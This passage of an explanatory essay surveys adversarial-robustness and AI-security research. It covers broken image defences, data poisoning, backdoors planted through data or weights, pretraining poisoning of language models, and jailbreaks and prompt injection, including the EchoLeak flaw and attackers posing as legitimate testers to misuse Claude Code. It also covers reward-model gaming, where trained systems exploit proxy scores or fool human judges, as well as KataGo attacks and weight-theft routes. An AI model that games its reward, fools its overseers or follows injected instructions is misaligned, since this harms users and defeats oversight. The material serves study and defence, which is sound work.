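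Mądry and colleagues' best digit classifier was right on more than 89 percent of pictures under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy under attack was 46 percent. Robust networks also had to be much larger than those that only handled ordinary pictures. They still wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach", meaning networks that withstand this kind of attack.

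### The defences that failed in 2018

Within a year, other researchers published defences with much better numbers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were claimed, without a formal proof, to be robust against attackers who know the weights. The study left out two defences that came with proofs and one that was claimed to stop only black-box attackers. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked each of the nine under the limits its designers had set.

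Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the slopes that attacks follow missing, random or numerically useless, so the attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. This code changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when they calculated the slopes, and left the classifier unchanged. If a defence relied on randomness, they averaged the slopes over many random draws.

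Their attacks broke six of the seven completely. The table gives five results for which they also report the accuracy in the original evaluation.

| Defence | Pictures | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the picture to remove the attacker's changes | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
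| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Their attack on Defense-GAN, a defence similar to PixelDefend, worked only 45 percent of the time, so they counted the defence as partly broken. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to what they had claimed. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the defence weaker.

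One warning sign was that adversarial examples made for a different model cut the accuracy of the combined thermometer defence to 67 percent, while its designers' own white-box attack had left it at 80 percent. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Another sign was that the designers of random resizing had considered a stronger attack and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues therefore asked for adaptive attacks, which a tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

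Classifiers have slowly improved on the original problem. In *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, the most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 75.28 percent of attacked pictures at ε = 8/255, up from 47 percent in 2018. Its robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, 93.6 percent compared with more than 99 percent for the best ordinary models.

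### Poisoning as a problem in two levels

A supplier who poisons training data has a harder calculation to make than the gun seller, because the weights don't exist yet. Let C be the clean data and P the planted data, which may be only a small share of the total. The supplier's problem has two levels:

choose P to maximise the loss of θ* on new data, where θ* is the θ that minimises the training loss on C and P together

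In adversarial training, the developer chooses weights while anticipating the attacker's best response. Poisoning reverses the order, so the attacker chooses data while anticipating the developer's best response. To find out exactly how well a candidate P works, the attacker has to train a model on it. Choosing the best P is a bilevel optimisation problem, which is intractable in general, although shortcuts often find good attacks.

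Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and training sets it to the number with the smallest total squared distance to the data, which is the mean. If 97 genuine points average 0 and an attacker plants 3 points at 100, the new mean is (97 × 0 + 3 × 100) / 100 = 3. If the attacker had planted them at 1,000, the mean would be 30. If planted points can lie anywhere, a single one can move θ as far as the attacker likes.

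The developer can limit the damage by discarding points that look wrong. If the developer discards everything more than 10 away from zero, the best the attacker can do is plant the three points at 10, which moves the mean to only 0.3. This works well if the developer knows that the genuine data centre on zero. Otherwise, the developer has to estimate the centre from data that include the planted points. Suppose 30 points in 100 are fake and the genuine ones lie close to zero. The attacker can move the mean to 3 if the centre is fixed at zero. If the developer estimates the centre instead, the planted points shift the estimate towards them, so points as far out as 14.3 pass the filter and the mean moves to 4.3.

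Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2016 agenda of accident problems, studied this kind of defence with Koh and Liang in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one, so they wanted a guarantee against all attacks of a given size. They studied defences that first remove outliers and then train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary.

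Their bound rests on a simple observation. Let p be the amount of planted data as a fraction of the clean data. For any fixed model θ, the planted points together can add no more than p times the loss of the single worst point that would get past the outlier filter. The attacker's damage is therefore at most:

U(θ) = average loss on the clean data + p × (largest loss of any point that passes the filter)

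This holds for every θ, so the developer can search for the θ that gives the lowest bound. The algorithm finds the worst point for the current model, adjusts the model to reduce U, and repeats. The worst points it finds also form an attack. If that attack does as much damage as the bound allows, no attacker could do much more damage.

Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the developer knew the true centre of each class. They used two sets of images, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other of dogs and fish, and added up to 30 percent planted data. No attack they tried pushed the error rate above 4 percent on either set, and the certified limits were 7 and 10 percent respectively. Film reviews were much easier to attack. With only 3 percent planted data, the error rate of a classifier that judged whether a review was positive rose from 12 to 23 percent. The reviews contained 89,527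 different words, many of them irrelevant to the judgement, which made it easier for an attacker to build fake reviews that the filter would accept.

They then had the developer estimate the centres from the poisoned data alone. At 5 percent planted data or less, they could still certify both image sets. At 30 percent, the attack moved the centres and raised the error rate on the digits from 1 percent to 40 percent. The limit had been 7 percent when the developer knew the true centres.

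These certificates are approximate. They assume that the dataset is large and that removing outliers does little harm to the clean data. They don't apply to neural networks, because the argument requires a convex loss function. The developer also needs clean data to calculate them. Steinhardt and colleagues intended them for comparing defences at the design stage. A year later, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) presented attacks that get past defences based on removing suspicious data.

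### Backdoors, planted through data or written by hand

An attacker who plants a backdoor must make the model f give the correct label, f(x) = y, on ordinary inputs and a label t of the attacker's choice, f(T(x)) = t, on inputs with an added trigger T. The trigger need not stay within the limit ε and can be as conspicuous as a sticker.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered companies that pay others to train their networks, which was common because training took weeks on expensive hardware. They built a classifier for American street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when a special sticker, the trigger, was on them. When they retrained the network for a different task, the backdoor partly survived, and the trigger lowered accuracy by 25 percent on average.

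An attacker who can edit the weights doesn't need to tamper with the training data. Suppose one corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every ordinary photograph, and the attacker sets that pixel's weight in the linear filter to −10. Scores on ordinary photographs stay the same, because −10 × 0 is 0, so no test on such photographs would reveal the change. A seller who makes the corner pixel white lowers the score by 10 and gets the pistol past the filter.

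In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) inserted backdoors into real networks by editing them directly. Across four datasets and four network designs, the backdoors worked more than 96 percent of the time. They could also evade many existing methods for finding or removing backdoors, because direct editing gives an attacker more freedom than poisoning does. Nicholas Carlini also called for defences against such hand-made backdoors in the 2021 agenda he co-wrote.

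There may be no complete defence against backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a way to add a backdoor to any model using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only query the model can't detect the backdoor. For certain training methods, the paper also describes backdoors that an inspector can't find even with the weights and all the training data. Both results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, and they don't rule out finding the cruder backdoors that real attackers may use. But they mean that a clean inspection can't prove that a model from an untrusted supplier is safe.

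### Language models and adaptive attacks

The exact definition of an adversarial example does not transfer well to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a chatbot lacks the correct label and the natural limit on the size of a change (ε) that an image classifier has. Nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer, so the loss is unclear, and an attacker can type anything. They consider even the original problem of small changes to images largely unsolved, and expect language models to be harder to defend and to evaluate.

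Researchers mainly study two kinds of attack on language models, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read for somebody else, such as a web page. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against these attacks. Most of the papers introducing the defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used enough computing power, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario.

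The cause is similar to that of the 2018 failures. Designers had tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs that were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues think this practice is worse than the one in image research ten years earlier. Language models are also harder to attack automatically than image classifiers, and skilled people often attack them more successfully than programs do, so a developer who runs only an automated test may find few attacks even when many exist.

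Some newer results are better for defenders. The defence in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) stopped 94 percent of a fixed set of attacks and did only modestly worse against a second AI model that was trying to break it. This test is still narrower than that of Nasr and colleagues, because a single AI model adapted the attacks. The design also has a proved limit on who can authorise an action, which held in all 12 attempts to get around it. A proof is more reassuring than a success rate here because it doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is.

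Developers also can't assume that each new model will be more robust than the last. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports attack success rates of 5.76 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent for the newer Fable 5, and 8.19 percent for Fable 5.1, a minor update. Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than static ones. Part of Fable 5's apparent robustness came from refusing to engage. It answered 56.1 percent of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5.1 answered 76.4 percent. These attack success rates are far below 90 percent, but rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on how long the attacker can keep trying.

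### How few documents are enough

Steinhardt and colleagues measured the attacker's strength as a share of the training data, and most research on poisoning language models did the same for years. This made larger models look safer, because an attacker would need to plant twenty times as many documents to poison a model trained on twenty times as much text. That sounds impractical for an outsider.

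Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of one kind of backdoor attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, each on an amount of text suited to its size. The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Larger models are trained on more clean text, but they also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects seem to cancel out.

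An outsider can easily place that much material in training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, cites an estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images. That is more than sixty times the share that was enough for the gibberish backdoor, although the two cases involve different kinds of model.

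The figure of 250 doesn't apply to every attack. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model that operates a computer run a program of the attacker's choosing. They poisoned only the initial training text, then trained the model further on clean data, as a developer would. When 0.1 percent of the text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, a model with 4 billion weights produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of prompts. The rate was 51.9 percent for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1 percent for one with 0.6 billion. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

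With only 2,500 planted documents and a different trigger, the rate at the largest size was 1.4 percent. That figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that an attacker needs more planted documents to produce complicated behaviour than to produce gibberish. A rate of 1.4 percent may still be useful to an attacker who can try many times.

Evidence on whether larger models are more vulnerable is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that their attack was stronger on larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, placed text in public web discussions to make models favour one name over another. After further training on clean data, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 percent of the bias, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15 percent. The attacks differ, since the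 propaganda attack shifts a general preference and the one Hu and colleagues used teaches a response to a specific trigger. Both groups tested models much smaller than the leading ones, so we can't yet infer much about leading models from either trend.

The share of poisoned data does matter when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general. In the example with the mean, doubling a small share of planted points roughly doubles the shift and quadruples the added squared error. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved that the damage generally grows with the square of the share when the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum. In the language models they trained, the damage instead grew as a fractional power of the share, and that power changed with model size and training time. A developer can dilute this kind of poison by adding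 clean text, but the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that this would do little against a simple backdoor.

### What the attacker can reach

In the formula for adversarial examples, the attacker chooses only the perturbation δ. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know everything about the classifier and the defence except the random numbers used at test time. But neither white-box nor black-box attackers may change the classifier's parameters, θ. Rando and colleagues explain that an attacker who could retrain an image classifier would not need adversarial examples, because they could train it to be inaccurate.

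In the formula for poisoning, the attacker adds poisoned data P but doesn't change the clean data C. Steinhardt and colleagues chose this rule because companies constantly collect new data, such as product reviews, while changing existing data "would require first compromising the system". They assumed the attacker knows the clean data and the training method. Hu and colleagues instead assumed an outsider who puts text on the web and knows nothing about the model's design or the developer's computers.

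| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker typically knows |
|---|---|---|
| White-box adversarial example | One input | The weights, the design and the defence |
| Black-box adversarial example | One input | Answers to queries |
| Data poisoning | A small share of the training data | Anything from nothing but the task to all the clean data |
| Backdoor through poisoning | A small share of the training data, and later an input | The same as for data poisoning |
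| Hand-made backdoor | The weights, and later an input | The weights and the design |

Only the hand-made backdoor requires the attacker to alter the weights directly. Hong and colleagues considered a dishonest supplier who trains the model and therefore has legitimate access to the weights. An intruder who could edit the weights file could usually also copy it.

NIST's catalogue of attacks lists six capabilities an attacker of an ordinary classifier might have: control over the training data, the labels, the model's weights, the inputs, or the source code, and the ability to send queries. Control over the weights means the ability to change them. The catalogue covers the ability to read them separately, under attacker knowledge, as something that makes other attacks stronger.

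## Why adversarial robustness was counted as safety research, and whether it was security

Researchers gave three reasons for including deliberate attackers, such as the gun seller with a retouched photograph, in research on preventing AI accidents. First, adversarial examples might be an early and manageable case of AI systems doing what nobody intended. Second, training one model to score highly according to another might have the same effect as an attack. Third, real attackers might target the models that companies deploy. Only the third reason involves a criminal or a vandal, so each reason needs its own kind of evidence.

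### A present-day case of unintended behaviour

In its 2017 post, OpenAI described the usual worry in AI safety as how to get learning agents to behave as their designers intend when the agents are far more intelligent than people. Nobody had such agents to experiment on, but simple image classifiers and agents that played video games already behaved in unintended ways. A change to the screen too subtle for a person to notice could make an agent playing Pong move its paddle down when it should have moved it up. OpenAI thought studying these failures would give researchers "some traction on AI safety".

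The argument also assumes, though OpenAI did not say so, that lessons from simple models will carry over to much more capable ones. Goodfellow and his co-authors had already taken a similar approach on a smaller scale, treating small changes to pixels as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and hoping that its solution would generalise. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), whose five authors included Goodfellow, reported that this had not happened. The best defences came from training directly against the attack used to measure them, and they did not seem to work against other kinds of attack.

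Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained, which nobody had yet broken within its limit on pixel changes. When the attacker could change the background freely but not the digit, the classifier's accuracy was zero, though people could still read the digits. Gilmer and colleagues also drew a line across the digit at a random angle and position. It took a median of six tries to cause an error, and the attacker needed no access to the weights or training data. If a defence doesn't transfer from faint changes to a line across a digit, we have little reason to expect it to transfer to agents more intelligent than their designers.

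The Pong agent fails because it misreads the screen, whereas an agent with the wrong objective might read everything correctly and still do harm, so better perception wouldn't help it. Adaptive attacks did carry over from image research, and researchers later used them to test defences for language models.

### Training as a search for errors

The second reason starts from the difficulty of writing down what people want. Developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that a model trained to maximise such a score is rewarded for finding the reward model's mistakes, much as someone designing adversarial examples looks for a classifier's mistakes. They called this proxy gaming. In a case they cite,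 an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

Write r(a) for the rating that people would give answer a if they judged it carefully, and e(a) for the reward model's error. The chatbot's training then pushes up:

score(a) = r(a) + e(a)

Training a chatbot to score well on a reward model can raise the score by improving the answers or by finding answers that the reward model overrates, and you can't tell from the score alone which has happened. Suppose a chatbot can answer a question in 1,000 ways. People would rate 999 of the answers between 0 and 10, and the reward model predicts these ratings perfectly. The last answer is gibberish that deserves 0, but the reward model gives it 50. The reward model would be right about 99.9 percent of randomly chosen answers, but a chatbot trained for long enough to maximise the score would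 give the gibberish every time.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that learned reward functions need adversarial robustness and that developers should regularly test them for loopholes. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, extended the argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on other AI systems to train or check it. FAR.AI called these other systems "helpers" and argued that the plans fail if the main system can exploit its helpers.

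FAR.AI noted that reward models for language had already given high scores to gibberish, so developers had to add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In another case, training produced a robot that fooled its human judges by only appearing to grasp an object. An algorithm that rewards whatever works can discover loopholes like these, but it can also discover a brilliant move. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such anecdotes, connects them to successes like Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that went against centuries of human convention.

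The danger depends on how developers use the helper. FAR.AI rated the risk of exploitation as high when the helper's judgement directly trains the main system. It rated the risk as low to medium when the main system only imitates human examples, or when the helper only inspects the finished system. These ratings were subjective, as were its estimates of when the problem would be solved, meaning that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It gave a 20 percent chance that this would happen before AI transforms the world, 45 percent that it would happen afterwards and 35 percent that it would never happen.

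One objection is that people can correct a reward model during training when they notice the chatbot exploiting it. FAR.AI agreed that this helps, but thought the chatbot might find new errors faster than people could correct them, or learn to fool the people too. A more optimistic objection is that these errors come from incompetence and will disappear as models improve. Go programs offered a way to test this because they were already far better than people.

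### Beating superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't see the weights, and KataGo did not learn from the games.

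KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained a new network in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. They trained it only on its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

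The first attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, which ended the game. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another attacker against the repaired KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games when the repaired KataGo played without search, and 95.7 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. The attacker also won 72 percent of 50 games against the original KataGo examining 10 million positions per move,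 which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training this attacker took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo.

The attacker lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned its trick by studying its games, then won more than 90 percent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people used the trick against several other leading programs.

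### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. The attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training against the improved KataGo, it won 47 percent of games with a slightly different version of the trick when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two new defences by training new attackers against each. In one of the new defences, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design was causing the vulnerability.

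| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions and newer attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers in the table used some version of the ring. A fifth attacker used a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions per move.

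The defences did make attacks harder. An attacker trained separately against the nine-round defender won 81 percent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. They thought learning to resist a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

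These results came after the agendas of 2016 to 2021, so they can't explain why the agendas included robustness. They are, however, good evidence against the hope that making systems more capable also makes them robust. Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, because the attacker has few options and players must resist an opponent to win. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might still be unusually vulnerable. The comparison with reward models is also imperfect, because KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker learned, but developers can update a reward model during training.

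Even if we accept the argument, it supports research on robustness to arbitrary inputs. A chatbot in training can produce any text, so a reward model that resists only small changes to its inputs would still be easy to exploit. FAR.AI itself was more excited about designing safety methods that still work when a helper model has been fooled, because many people had already worked on robustness and made only modest progress.

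### Toy games and real attackers

The third reason for studying adversarial examples was that someone might use them in an attack. OpenAI's example was a stop sign altered with stickers or paint so that a self-driving car would mistake it for another sign. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would follow the rules that researchers had set. Under the standard rules, an attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. More than fifty recent papers on defences used these rules. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that such papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

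They sorted attackers by what they can submit, and looked for a plausible case of each.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can see | No compelling example found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguised face at an entrance watched by a camera and guards |
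| Anything that carries a particular message or does a particular job | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face used to unlock a stolen phone |

A pirate can crop the picture without annoying viewers, and a spammer can write each message from scratch. The stop sign was a weak example because a vandal could knock it over, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Someone who wants to avoid a traffic camera can cover the number plate with fake mud. Ordinary forgery may work better than an adversarial cheque, because a bank teller who compares the adversarial cheque's image with the transaction would notice the wrong amount.

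Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. A gun seller could do this by uploading one unedited photograph after another. Many defences make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about this, and the paper includes his dissent. He thought the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He therefore thought developers should estimate how often attackers will be present and choose a model accordingly. In one comparison he cited, a robust model was better than an undefended one only if attackers using a particular method were present at least 7.1 percent of the time.

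Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turned this trade-off into a simple formula. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model makes fewer errors when:

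z < A × p

If a model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of its inputs are attacks, a robust version must be at least 94.05 percent accurate to be worth using. This ignores the cost of training, which can be more than a thousand times higher for the robust version. Raff and colleagues therefore advised most companies against robust models. But the result depends heavily on the cost of a successful attack. If an error on an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, adding that cost to the formula makes the robust model the better choice even if it loses 47 percentage points of accuracy. A company whose filter keeps guns off a marketplace might reasonably use such a figure.

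Gilmer and colleagues advised researchers who claimed to improve security to start with a real system and a realistic attacker. They praised earlier work on spam filters for addressing a trick spammers actually used, misspelling suspicious words. They recommended testing simple attacks before sophisticated ones, and leaving some kinds of alteration out of training to see how a defence handles unfamiliar ones. They added that the best defence may lie outside the model, such as having a voice assistant alert its owner whenever it receives a command. They advised researchers who couldn't name a realistic attacker to present their work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security.

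### What companies worried about

Companies that used machine learning were also sceptical. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a machine-learning developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, most of them in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity. One security analyst named targeted phishing e-mails and malware as the main threats and said adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to it.

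When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack on machine learning would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning and six chose model stealing. Only two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical ones, such as altered stop signs. Kumar and colleagues suggested that organisations worried about poisoning because they remembered Tay, a chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages. Research on adversarial machine learning nevertheless grew quickly. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) counted more than 2,300 papers in six years.

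Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. About 17 percent said yes, but only five described something the researchers could identify as an attack on machine learning. Three described misleading inputs. Two of those cases involved self-driving vehicles, and the people reporting them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the clearest case of poisoning, workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Other respondents described data breaches, botnets and intruders who used their computers to mine cryptocurrency.

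Five cases among 139 people suggest that these attacks were uncommon, but they may have been undercounted. Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect an attack on a model. A seller who gets a pistol past the filter leaves behind an ordinary-looking listing, which is harder to notice than the large bill a cryptocurrency miner runs up.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and four colleagues, 2022) made a broader case against the research. It argued that security teams had not made defences against adversarial examples a priority because real attackers use simple tactics. It found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients against a system that detects network intrusions. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders normally can't see the gradients of such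 a system or send it queries freely.

A model is still vulnerable if attackers can fool it without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes how an attacker might do this by making random changes to a file, keeping whichever works best, and repeating. Gradients make the search more efficient, but both methods exploit the same weakness.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

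Chatbots have since made the threat practical, through jailbreaks and prompt injection. In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An e-mail with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak a user's private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

Criminals and spies have also used such methods. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was running defensive tests for a legitimate cybersecurity firm.

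OpenAI was therefore right in 2017 to expect people to attack deployed models. But the hackers used a cover story, which is closer to the simple tactics that Apruzzese and colleagues described than to a calculated change in pixels. Chatbot users can type whatever they like, so they belong in the last rows of Gilmer and colleagues' table, and defences designed for invisible changes do little to stop them. Tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that developers still have no reliable replacement for those defences.

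### What kind of security this was

Research on spam filters, malware detectors and jailbreaks is security in the ordinary sense, because somebody has a reason to attack and the defender is trying to protect the integrity of a model's answers. But Raff and colleagues distinguish robustness from security, which they take to include the infrastructure for maintaining, checking and deploying a model. A company can often reduce security risk in that infrastructure without changing the model.

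Research on reward models uses methods similar to those of security research, but the "attacker" is a training process that the developer started. FAR.AI noted that a developer could protect an immature AI system from outsiders by training it on an isolated network or letting only a few people use it. Neither measure would protect a reward model from the chatbot being trained, because the two have to interact.

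Most of the papers that Gilmer and colleagues criticised are better described as research on the reliability of machine learning. Like security engineers, the researchers assumed a capable opponent and tested the worst case. But they mostly did not ask who would want to attack the system and whether that person had an easier way to do it, which a security engineer would ask first.

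## Weight theft and lab compromise, and why robustness does not cover them

A rival that wants the weapon filter can bribe an engineer to copy the weights file, without needing to study the filter's outputs. Research on adversarial examples and poisoning does little to prevent this, because whether the bribe works doesn't depend on how well the filter classifies photographs.

### Asset, access path and harm

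Weight theft is an attack on the secrecy of one file, the file that holds a model's weights. The thief has to get access to a copy and move it somewhere else. The developer can't recall that copy, so it permanently loses sole control over the model, and the thief may use the model to harm other people.

The harm from a lab compromise depends on what the intruder does. Many would copy the weights, but an intruder could also sabotage a training run or read about the developer's unpublished research.

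| Attack | Asset | Access path | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Correct answers | The queries open to any customer | Wrong answers for as long as the trick works |
| Model extraction | Secrecy of the model | The queries open to any customer | A partial or approximate copy |
| Weight theft | Secrecy of the weights file | Any computer, drive or person with a copy | An exact copy that the developer can't recall |
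| Lab compromise | Control of the developer's systems | Accounts, software, suppliers, staff or buildings | Theft, sabotage or spying |

Weights can be stolen without anyone breaking into the lab or fooling the model when outsiders already have the file. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model.

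### The main routes

For its report on securing model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model. It looked for evidence that each method had worked in a real attack on some digital system. When it found no public evidence, it relied on experts who knew of secret cases or who thought the method was likely to work soon.

Most of the routes would be familiar to any company with valuable files. Attackers can trick an employee into revealing a password, or find an exposed one, and then use the account to gain wider permissions. They can bribe or blackmail an insider, or get an accomplice hired. They can also tamper with the software supply chain, which is the outside code, equipment and services the developer relies on. With physical access, they can attach a device to a computer, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that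 gives an attacker full remote control. The most extreme routes are armed break-ins and military takeovers.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, and agreed that insiders were a serious danger. They disagreed more about methods that only a few governments use, such as reading secrets from the signals electronic equipment gives off. RAND thinks its assessments may understate the threat because most advanced operations never become public.

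Only five of the 38 routes are specific to AI. Two of these, model extraction and distillation, work through queries. A third is a prompt that causes a model to run an attacker's code on the developer's machines. A model that recognised such prompts would close this route, so robustness has some value against theft. RAND left out data poisoning because it is less likely to contribute to weight theft.

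### How long the copying takes

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up:

175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 billion bytes = 350 gigabytes (GB)

A byte is eight bits, so a thief has to move 2,800 gigabits. At one gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, this takes 2,800 seconds, or about 47 minutes. In general, if N is the number of weights, b the bytes per weight and r the speed in bits per second:

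time in seconds = 8 × N × b / r

RAND notes that the largest models already take up terabytes, which makes them easier to guard because a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights.

| Speed limit | 350 GB | 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 5 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 47 minutes | 4.4 hours |
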